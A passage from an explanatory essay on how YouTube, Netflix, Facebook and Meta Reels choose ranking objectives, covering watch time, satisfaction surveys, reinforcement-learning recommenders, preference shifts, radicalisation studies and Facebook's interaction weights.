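When few people click, 1 − c is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. The model's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so the system takes the exponential of that output to predict watch time.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. A video of real match highlights gets 20 clicks, and those viewers watch for 5 minutes each. A misleading video gets 60 clicks, and those viewers watch for half a minute each. A click model would rank the misleading video first because it gets three times as many clicks. The weighted model would rank the highlights first, because their odds are 100/980, or about 0.10 minutes per impression, compared with 30/940, or about 0.03, for the misleading video.

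The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. If half of all viewers clicked, the odds would be twice the true expected watch time. A more basic limitation is that a 30-second video can't score more than 30 seconds per showing, even if it perfectly answers the viewer's question.

### Adding satisfaction

In a 2021 account, YouTube said it had concluded that "not all watchtime is equal". The engineer who wrote it recalls staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or improving at cooking. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive viewer describes the same problem.

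YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so the company trains a model on the answers it has to predict how everyone else would respond. It withholds some answers from training to check the predictions.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system that predicts several behaviours separately because no single one reflects a video's value to the user. *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) summarises the two groups of predictions: engagement objectives, which include clicks and time spent, and satisfaction objectives, which include likes and dismissals. The system combines the predictions into one score, much like the weighted sum for a social media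 feed. It also corrects for having data only on videos that YouTube chose to show.

The paper doesn't disclose the exact objective, and a score could include satisfaction but give it almost no weight. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, cites the 2019 paper in arguing that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. YouTube disputes this, and the published description isn't detailed enough to show who is right.

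Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* covers 3,362 videos that volunteers in 91 countries regretted watching and reported between July 2020 and May 2021, including misinformation, violence and hate speech. YouTube had recommended the video in 71% of the reports. Mozilla also says that recommendations drive most viewing on YouTube, and if they drove about 71% of the volunteers' viewing, recommended videos would be no more regrettable than the rest. Still, the reports show that many regretted videos remained in circulation while YouTube was using watch time and surveys.

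YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone because, as it points out, people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators rate videos for accuracy and potential harm, a model extends their judgements to the whole site, and the recommender demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the site's rules. YouTube says that when it began doing this in 2019, Americans' watch time on recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

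According to YouTube, an earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that is right, the ranking had been promoting videos that reduced total watch time, even though it was supposed to increase it.

### Rewards over a sequence

The 2016 model scores one impression at a time. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise reward over a sequence of recommendations. A video's reward is zero if the user doesn't click on it. Otherwise it reflects various user activities, plus the rewards that follow over the next 4 to 10 hours. If a video leads someone to watch three more, the rewards for those three therefore count towards its own. This system only selects candidate videos, and a separate model does the final ranking.

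The main difficulty is that the training data come from older recommenders, which showed some videos far more often than others. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old recommender favours the worst items, choosing the 1-point item ten times as often as the 10-point item. Without correction, the new recommender learns to choose each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old one chose it. It therefore picks the best item only 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst.

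The remedy is to multiply each training example by

(probability that the new system chooses the item) / (probability that the old system chose it)

With this correction, the simulated system learned to choose the best item every time. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by applying such ratios across several steps.

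In a live test on YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that came from outside the most frequently nominated videos. The number of videos people viewed rose by 0.53%, and watch time didn't change significantly. Chen and colleagues concluded that users were "getting more enjoyment". When they adapted the correction to a page of several recommendations, watch time rose by 0.85% and the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%, which they also considered a better experience. Both changes may have been improvements, but neither test measured enjoyment, and counting a rise in either views or watch time as an improvement makes a favorable result easier to find.

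Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, put survey answers into this kind of reward. They worked mostly at Google and tested the method on a large commercial platform that they don't name. They had more than two million survey responses, which showed that people who finished the same share of an item could differ widely in how satisfied they were. But only about 2% of people answered a survey, and only about one engagement in thousands came with a rating. They therefore trained a model to estimate the probability that a person was satisfied, and used

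reward = engagement × predicted satisfaction

Multiplying engagement directly by predicted satisfaction reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. Setting the reward to zero whenever predicted satisfaction fell below 0.75 worked better. Suppose one video holds a viewer for 14 minutes with a predicted satisfaction of 0.70, and another for 10 minutes with 0.90. Multiplication alone gives the first video the higher reward, 9.8 to 9.0, but the threshold reduces its reward to zero.

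Over more than a month, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%, compared with a system that rewarded engagement alone. Both measures came from a second predictive model, so they could partly reflect that model's errors. But the actual survey answers also improved, with five-star ratings up 0.48% and one- and two-star ratings down 1.89%. Dislikes, which the satisfaction model hadn't used, fell by 1.11%.

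The effects are small, but this system was only one of several nominating items. A bigger limitation is that the surveys ask about single items from a person's recent history, so someone could give every video five stars and still regret how much time they spent watching.

These papers describe past systems and experiments, and YouTube may well rank videos differently today. Pritchard (2026), in *YouTube Algorithm 2026*, a round-up on a small technology site, reports that YouTube has confirmed it prioritises satisfaction over watch time. According to MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026), YouTube said in October 2026 that it would change how it ranks Shorts, its short videos, to favour originality. Neither source gives the weights, so outsiders can't tell how many minutes of watching outweigh a poor rating.

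Satisfaction also remains difficult to measure across the industry. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) finds that explicit ratings are extremely sparse and most methods rely instead on user behaviour or strong assumptions.

### The incentive to change what people want

A recommender rewarded for engagement over time can increase its total reward by finding videos that suit a person's tastes, or by shifting those tastes towards something that produces more engagement. The shift can happen without anyone intending it. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, training will favour whatever sequence of videos leads people towards them.

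Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user's taste is an angle on a circle, and everyone starts near 130°. Users choose more predictably when their tastes are near 80° or, especially, 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also tend to adopt tastes they expect the recommender to serve well.

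Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that maximises immediate engagement with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence of recommendations. They valued the videos that users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
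|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted system, which would count as a success on an ordinary engagement measure. But judged by the users' original tastes, the videos had slightly negative value. The third recommender's objective weights all three measures equally, which in effect penalises the recommender for changing users' tastes. It kept those tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been, but produced about 30% less engagement than unrestricted reinforcement learning.

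A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained another model on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. A penalised system trained only on these predictions did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users. In principle, a company could make such predictions before releasing a new ranking.

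The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, but gives little evidence of how strong it is on YouTube. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which shifting tastes would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. Their method also assumes a known rule for how tastes lead to choices. The penalty does not distinguish manipulation from education, so it could penalise a recommender that gradually taught someone to enjoy opera.

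A recommender may even be designed to influence its users. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), from Google researchers, uses a simulation to study how its methods "learn to influence user interests and the quality of documents consumed". Satisfaction in that simulation depends entirely on document quality, so steering users to better documents necessarily makes them more satisfied. With a reward based on watch time, the same methods could steer users toward whatever keeps them watching.

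The 4-to-10-hour window in YouTube's 2018 system reduces the danger somewhat, because the reward gives no direct credit for changes in taste whose benefits come weeks later. Some danger remains because a mood or a craving can change within an evening. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, even the short-sighted recommender changed people's tastes, though much less.

### Whether recommendations change opinions

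The best-known version of this worry is that YouTube leads people towards political extremism. Researchers have tested it by auditing what YouTube recommends, tracking what people watch, and running experiments on how recommendations affect their views.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts that imitated viewers with different political leanings. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as the accounts followed more recommendations. A growing proportion of recommendations came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts, although the recommendations didn't become meaningfully more extreme in ideology.

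Automated accounts that follow recommendation after recommendation may not behave like people, who often know what they want to watch. Another team therefore had each bot repeat a real person's viewing history before following recommendations, then compared what the bot saw with what the person went on to watch. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes one of the researchers, Manoel Ribeiro, as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. On this evidence, people's own choices account for more of their extreme viewing than the recommender does. The viewing histories date from 2021 and 2022, after YouTube had begun demoting borderline videos, so the result doesn't rule out that the earlier system steered people toward extreme content.

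Averages could also hide harm to a small group. A study of real viewers published by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, found that people who scored high on a measure of racial resentment accounted for more than 90% of views of "alternative" and extremist channels. When someone watched a video from an extremist channel, 29.3% of the recommendations beside it were for videos of the same kind. Only 2.1% of participants followed any of these recommendations to an extremist channel. YouTube seems to have served people who were already interested more than it drew in new viewers, but a steady supply of these videos may still harm that group.

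None of this measures whether watching changes people's views. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested that in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site and manipulated its recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. The recommendations had only limited effects on polarisation.

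These experiments are good evidence against the idea that one biased session radicalises an ordinary viewer, but much weaker evidence about years of daily use or about the small group that watches most of the extremist videos. They also measure political opinions, while Carroll and colleagues' simulation concerns tastes in content. A person could come to prefer faster, angrier videos without changing their position on immigration or taxes, and the experiments weren't designed to detect that.

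### The case for engagement

Despite these faults, engagement carries information about value. People usually have something else they could be doing, so a recommender that nobody used would probably not be serving anyone well. Some of the best recent evidence comes from Netflix, which sells subscriptions and so has a reason to care whether people think the service is worth paying for.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million American Netflix users and about 7,000 films and shows. They estimated that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix replaced its recommender with the type of algorithm it used a decade earlier, by 12% with a list ranked by popularity, and by 16% with random recommendations. To check the model, they ran an experiment that randomly changed how prominently Netflix recommended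 different categories. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch between correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results.

Zielnicki and colleagues tested whether recommendations raise viewing simply by putting a title in front of people. They compared the chance that a typical user who was recommended a title would watch it with the chance that an average user would watch it without a recommendation. They attribute 51.3% of the difference to users who were already more likely to watch the title, 41.9% to recommendations reaching the people on whom they had most effect, and only 6.8% to exposure alone. Titles of middling popularity gained the most, and people's viewing was more varied than it would have been under the older algorithm or the popularity list. Both findings are encouraging given Besbes and colleagues' result that maximising engagement can eliminate niche items,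 although very niche titles gained less.

Zielnicki and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, treat engagement as a good proxy for the recommender's value to the company. They base this on earlier research in which engagement and variety correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and with people keeping their subscriptions. They do not make precise claims about the recommender's value to users.

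Goodhart's law is one reason for that caution. Autoplay, for example, could raise engagement without making people more likely to stay. Retention is also a limited measure of value, because a subscriber who stays presumably thinks the service is worth at least its price but might have valued a different recommender far more. Staying is even weaker evidence on YouTube, which most people use for free, because viewers don't have to decide each month whether the site is still worth paying for.

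## Facebook's points for interactions and its later use of surveys

Like YouTube, Facebook came to doubt that time spent was a good guide to value, but it chose a different replacement. In January 2018 it began to rank its News Feed by how much people were likely to interact with one another, a measure it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, said Facebook was slightly overvaluing people's time and undervaluing their "meaningful interactions".

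Outsiders know a good deal about MSI because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed many internal documents in 2021. The documents include the points Facebook gave each kind of interaction and years of argument among staff about whether those numbers were right.

### Two reasons for the change

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading professional content was worse for people than interacting with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

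In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz reported a second, less publicised reason found in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. An employee gave both reasons in an internal training video, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

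The two aims are compatible if the posts people comment on also bring them closer together, and the formula was based on the assumption that they do.

### The formula

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, gives the scale for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
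| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or so. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Shorter comments earned 15 points, according to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*. (The published accounts differ on some details, such as the value of an RSVP.)

Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

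These points measured past interactions, so Facebook could use them to judge how well the whole feed was doing. To order posts for a particular viewer, it had to predict interactions.

In a hypothetical example, one post is a graduation photograph that only the graduate's friends respond to, and the other is an argument between strangers about a new cycle lane. Interactions between friends are assumed to count in full.

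| | Points each | Photograph | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 15 |
| Love reactions | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Angry reactions | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Short comments | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Long comments | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Total before adjustment | | 450 | 2,015 |
| Closeness multiplier | | 1 | 0.3 |
| Final score | | 450 | 604.5 |

The photograph scores lower than the argument even though it gets twice as many interactions, all of them friendly and between people who know each other. If the argument took place inside a group, where the multiplier is 0.5, it would score more than twice as much as the photograph.

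Almost 90% of the argument's points come from long comments. The angry reactions hardly matter here, because the argument would still score higher, by about 560 to 450, if they were worth nothing.

### Choosing the numbers in a month

According to an internal note from 21 December 2017, Facebook's News Feed team adopted the new goal in November and had "a little over one month" to set these weights, which determine how much a like counts compared with a comment.

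Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also analysed experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback.

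The survey measured what an interaction was worth to the people taking part, and the experiments measured whether it got someone to post again. Neither measured whether other people scrolling through the feed would be glad to see the post. A long comment could therefore deserve a high weight because it encouraged the person who received it, but that weight also affected what everyone else saw. Jenna Burrell, of the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz, in a related criticism, that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

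Facebook replied that a "significant amount" of research led to MSI and that it had tested three strengths of the new scale on some users before launch. It also said the change was less dramatic than it sounded, because the ranking already used likes, comments and shares.

The change succeeded at first by Facebook's own measures. According to an internal note from November 2019, MSI raised interactions, revenue and the number of daily users during 2018. It's less clear whether time spent rose or fell. Hagey and Horwitz report that it fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the 2019 note lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose.

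The gains were uneven and didn't last. By April 2018 the new ranking was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook had chosen 11 countries in which to combine MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

Data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. However, one memo reported that people found posts shared by close connections more meaningful, and that these posts were more trustworthy. The part of the change that favoured close friends seems to have worked roughly as Zuckerberg said it would, and the problems came mostly from the points for comments and reshares.

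### Publishers and parties adapt

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive content was spreading best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. Even if all the comments were short and came from strangers, they alone would have been worth 72,000 points. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

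BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so it had a motive to complain. But that November, a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher warned that some publishers would choose profit over their audience's well-being, and that the incentives did not appear to match Facebook's mission.

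European political parties had noticed too, and told Facebook researchers, who described their comments in an internal report in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and said the new algorithm was the reason. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but added that "you use what works".

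This is the adversarial version of Goodhart's law. A test run before launch is unlikely to detect it, because publishers and parties are still writing posts for the old ranking.

### The angry reaction falls from five points to zero

In 2017, before it launched MSI, Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of a like (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Washington Post). Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes a little more effort than a like and signals a stronger feeling. In a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces, a Facebook employee asked whether the higher weight would fill the feed with controversial posts.

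| Date | Weight of an angry reaction | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" rise to 2 |

Facebook had evidence against the angry reaction well before the last two cuts. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. Staff proposed giving different reactions different weights, but managers dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Caution here meant not judging between emotions. Some staff had argued that anger was a core human emotion, or that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on it.

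Research showing that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts helped change the decision. The exact number was still chosen partly for public relations reasons. In July 2020, staff asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the reductions were. Facebook was also adjusting other weights around then. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. A comment of just a full stop had been worth as much as 15 likes.

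According to a 2020 document, users clicked the angry reaction 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for "like". At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from those three sources. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singled out anger when Facebook had raised the weight of all the new emojis. That is a fair point about Facebook's intentions, but a small share of the points can still have a large effect if it falls mostly on a few harmful posts.

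Facebook could also halve the ranking score of a post it judged harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, so halving its score usually pushed it well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Those posts could stay at the top of the feed even with half their score.

### When the measure limits its own repair

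MSI also affected which fixes Facebook was willing to make. One part of the ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other kinds of posts. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." An internal Facebook note proposes a similar extension in "at-risk" countries, where Facebook's software failed to recognise many political posts. The measures for judging that experiment included MSI, visits, misinformation and inflammatory content.

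Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for healthier relationships, but two years later a proposal to make the feed healthier had to avoid lowering MSI. The harm by then is hard to describe as an oversight. Korinek and Balwit describe a hypothetical developer who learns that a feed is harmful and either corrects it or carries on, and Facebook did some of each. In August 2021 it announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits.

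### What the documents establish

The documents are strong evidence of what the weights were and what staff believed, but weaker evidence of how the weights affected society.

An internal post can be just one employee's opinion. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a presentation arguing that ranking had devalued friendship on the site, and colleagues disagreed with it in the comments. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* quotes a former member of Facebook's integrity staff who was uneasy about how journalists were reporting on the papers in general.

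The findings also differ in how well they show cause and effect. Angry reactions were more common on misinformation, but this correlation doesn't show that the weight caused people to see more misinformation. The improvement after Facebook removed the weight suggests that it did. The parties' accounts are better evidence of motive than of effect, since a party that enjoys attacking its opponents has good reason to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also mention that insults and threats on public Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Those clashes could easily explain the rise, and the period began before Facebook introduced MSI.

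Facebook's reply was that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before it existed. This is probably true, but it answers a bigger charge than most of its own staff were making. They were mainly arguing that the ranking rewarded angry and misleading posts, and on that narrower point the evidence is good. Whether such posts then changed people's politics requires an experiment that measures political views, like the ones academics ran on Meta's feeds around the 2020 election. (Meta is the name Facebook's parent company took in October 2021.)

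### How to choose better weights

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, set out three properties that should determine how much a behaviour counts:

- Value-faithfulness is how much likelier a person is to do it with an item they value than with one they don't. They define value as what a person would think on reflection.
- Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for the people who make content to produce the behaviour artificially.
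- Noise is how much error there is in predicting the behaviour.

In their model, two producers compete to be ranked first for one user. For each behaviour, the platform's prediction is

prediction = true value + bias + producer's effort + noise

where the bias covers reasons for engaging that have nothing to do with value. The user is best off when the more valuable item comes first as often as possible, and the weights that achieve this follow a simple rule:

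best weight for a behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness / variance of its prediction

Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3, while "wow" reactions have a value-faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.1. Likes are the better sign of value, but dividing faithfulness by variance gives 2 for likes and 4 for wows, so wows should count twice as much. If the platform predicts a signal badly, that signal mostly adds errors to the ranking, even if it is faithful to value.

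Facebook's weights did poorly on all three properties. Long comments and angry reactions weren't faithful to value, since people often write at length because they object to something. Zuckerberg once told users they could use the angry reaction to show they disliked a post, although the ranking would then show them more posts like it. Some behaviours were also easy to fake, as the single-character comments show. The weights amplified noise too, because a weight of 30 multiplies prediction errors by 30. Overestimating the chance of a long comment by one percentage point raises a post's score as much as overestimating the chance of a like by 30 percentage points.

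The model also predicts how hard producers will try to game each behaviour:

effort ∝ weight / cost of manipulating the behaviour

If long comments and likes were equally easy to provoke, producers would put 30 times as much effort into provoking comments. Both producers in the model make the same effort, so the ranking doesn't change. The producers waste their work, but the user loses nothing. Milli and colleagues point out that this no longer holds if the effort changes how good the item is. On Facebook it evidently did. When a Polish party went from 50% negative posts to 80%, its followers had different posts to read, whatever order they appeared in.

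To test the rule, Milli and colleagues used data on about 70 million links that people had shared publicly on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and judged the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. For each month of 2017, they ranked links using weights calculated from the previous month's data. These weights favoured "love" and "wow". By this definition of value, the resulting rankings delivered more than those based on Facebook's five-to-one weights or on value-faithfulness alone. They also contained less misinformation and more links to high-quality sites, although the method wasn't designed to achieve either.

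The comparison covers only likes and emoji reactions, not the 30 points for a long comment. It also reorders links that people had already seen on Facebook, so publishers could not respond to the new weights. Using "love" reactions to measure value is convenient but not obviously correct, since a sober report on a famine might be well worth reading and get hardly any. Milli and colleagues call this choice illustrative and suggest that a platform could use surveys instead.

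### A survey for Reels

Facebook had used surveys before it built one into the ranking of Reels, its short videos. According to Search Engine Journal, it had already announced four signals based on user feedback, which it would add to its existing engagement signals. The 2018 change was partly an attempt to get people away from passive viewing, but by the time of the Reels survey, use of the site had shifted toward video. In November 2025 a US federal judge found that Americans now spend most of their time on Facebook watching videos, and that Reels is its most-used part (PPC Land, 2026).

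Reels come largely from people the viewer doesn't know, so a formula built around friends is of little use in ranking them. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that surveys viewers. Each day, viewers in randomly selected sessions see one question about the video they have just watched, to be answered on a scale from 1 to 5: "To what extent does this video match your interests?"

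This produces thousands of answers a day, a tiny number compared with the videos people watch. Like YouTube, Meta trains a model to predict the missing answers, which it does in three steps:

1. The main ranking model has already predicted how the viewer will respond to each video, for instance whether they will like it or share it.
2. For the videos with a survey answer, a small second model learns which combinations of these predictions go with a good answer. To make this easier, Meta reduces the five possible answers to two, and it gives more weight to the sorts of people who seldom respond.
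3. Since the main model makes its predictions for every video, the small model can then estimate an answer for every video, including those nobody has rated.

The second model can be small because it only has to learn how the main model's predictions relate to people's survey answers, and doesn't have to learn from scratch what football or cookery videos look like.

Meta had previously used hand-written rules to guess people's interests. According to the surveys, only 48.3% of the videos those rules picked matched people's interests, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The rules found 45.4% of the videos people would have said matched their interests, and the model found 66.1%. The model is much better, but more than a third of its picks are still wrong and it misses about a third of the true matches.

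In the final ranking, a video with a high predicted match gets a modest boost and one with a low match moves down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, to decide which videos to consider. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention (whether people keep coming back) also improved, but gives no figure in its post.

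The feed also showed more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. Unlike in Besbes and colleagues' model, this came with higher engagement.

The higher ratings are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because Meta judged the system by the same question it had trained the system to score well on. Like YouTube's star ratings, the question also covers only one video at a time, so the answers can't show whether someone regrets an evening of watching.

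### Asking whether people will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, other researchers at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) compared that question with two alternatives. They collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each of the three questions in 18 countries. The questions were whether a video matched people's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it.

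They then tried to predict who would come back the next day. A model that used people's past and current behaviour, along with details of the video and the viewer, was right 78% of the time.

| Information used | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Adding "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Adding "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |
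| Adding "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning helped significantly. The interest question added little, which is a little surprising because Meta reports that ranking Reels by it improved retention. Both results can be true, since one person's opinion of one video may barely predict whether they will open the app tomorrow, while a feed with hundreds of slightly better-matched videos could still bring more people back.

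Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict answers to the return question for videos nobody had rated. They changed the ranking only when the prediction was fairly confident:

- if the predicted probability p of a positive answer was above 0.76, they added a fixed boost to the video's score
- if p was below 0.38, they subtracted an amount proportional to 0.38 − p
- otherwise they left the score alone

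They set the upper limit so that about 80% of boosts would be correct. They accepted 60% for demotions, so viewers would have wanted to come back for about 40% of the demoted videos.

In a 14-day experiment, visits per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large as the gain. Complaints changed more, with reported content falling by 1.36% and people choosing "not interested" 2.6% less often. The drop in complaints is at least some sign that users were better off, because a platform can't reduce complaints simply by keeping people watching.

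Even so, the return question measures something the platform wants. The guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example could truthfully say they will eat more crisps if the host refills the bowl, while hoping that the host won't. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results concern short-term return and don't establish any longer-run value to users.

### What surveys can add to engagement

*Ranking by Engagement* (2023) distinguishes several things a platform might want to know about a post besides whether someone will engage with it. These include whether the post does well on an objective measure such as a fact-check, whether it could offend or harm people, whether the user says they want more like it, and how much seeing it contributes to the user's long-term retention. Nobody can observe that contribution directly, so platforms have to infer it from experiments.

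Engagement is still useful despite these problems. In a May 2018 presentation that Cameron and colleagues describe, a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". Usage dropped immediately when Facebook turned ranking off, and people preferred ranked feeds to chronological ones. But the employee also thought that ranking had made people's experience worse. If a feed hides dull acquaintances, people have little reason not to add them as friends, so they add more of them and then share less that is personal. A company comparing the two feeds over a few weeks would see the rise in usage long before it saw any change in whom people added or what they shared.

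Surveys fill some of the gap. In Milli and colleagues' terms, a survey answer is more faithful to value than a click but much noisier, because there are so few answers. Answers are also hard to game directly, since a video maker can't tell who will be surveyed. But Meta's systems rank videos by predicted answers rather than real ones, and much of each prediction comes from likes, shares and other behaviour. A video maker who can inflate those may also be able to inflate the predicted answer.

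Collecting more survey answers wouldn't solve every problem. People who respond to surveys differ from those who ignore them, and weighting can correct only for differences the company knows about. In Bakhshi and colleagues' results, three reasonable questions about the same kind of video gave answers that overlapped only partly. This makes it hard to accept without qualification the approach of recent work on video recommendation, such as *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, which treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of true satisfaction. The company still has to decide which question to ask, much as it once had to decide how many points to give a comment. Surveys of viewers also leave out everyone else a feed affects.

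### Letting outsiders check

Almost everything known about MSI's effects comes from a leak, and Meta is the source of almost all the information about the Reels survey. Two kinds of disclosure would make such systems easier to judge.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposed in *Better Feeds* (2025) that platforms test their ranking changes on holdout groups for at least a year and disclose the measures they use internally. A holdout group is a random set of users who keep the old ranking while everyone else gets the new one. A fourteen-day test is too short to find out whether people come to regret a habit. Facebook has used holdout groups, and the documents that Cameron and colleagues list include a survey of a group it held out from a 2018 ranking change.

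A year-long holdout would still miss some of the harm MSI caused. If publishers respond to a new ranking by writing angrier posts, people in the holdout group see those posts too, so the difference between the two groups understates the harm. Comparing whole countries or regions would reduce this problem, but Facebook's users differ so much between countries that the results would be harder to interpret.

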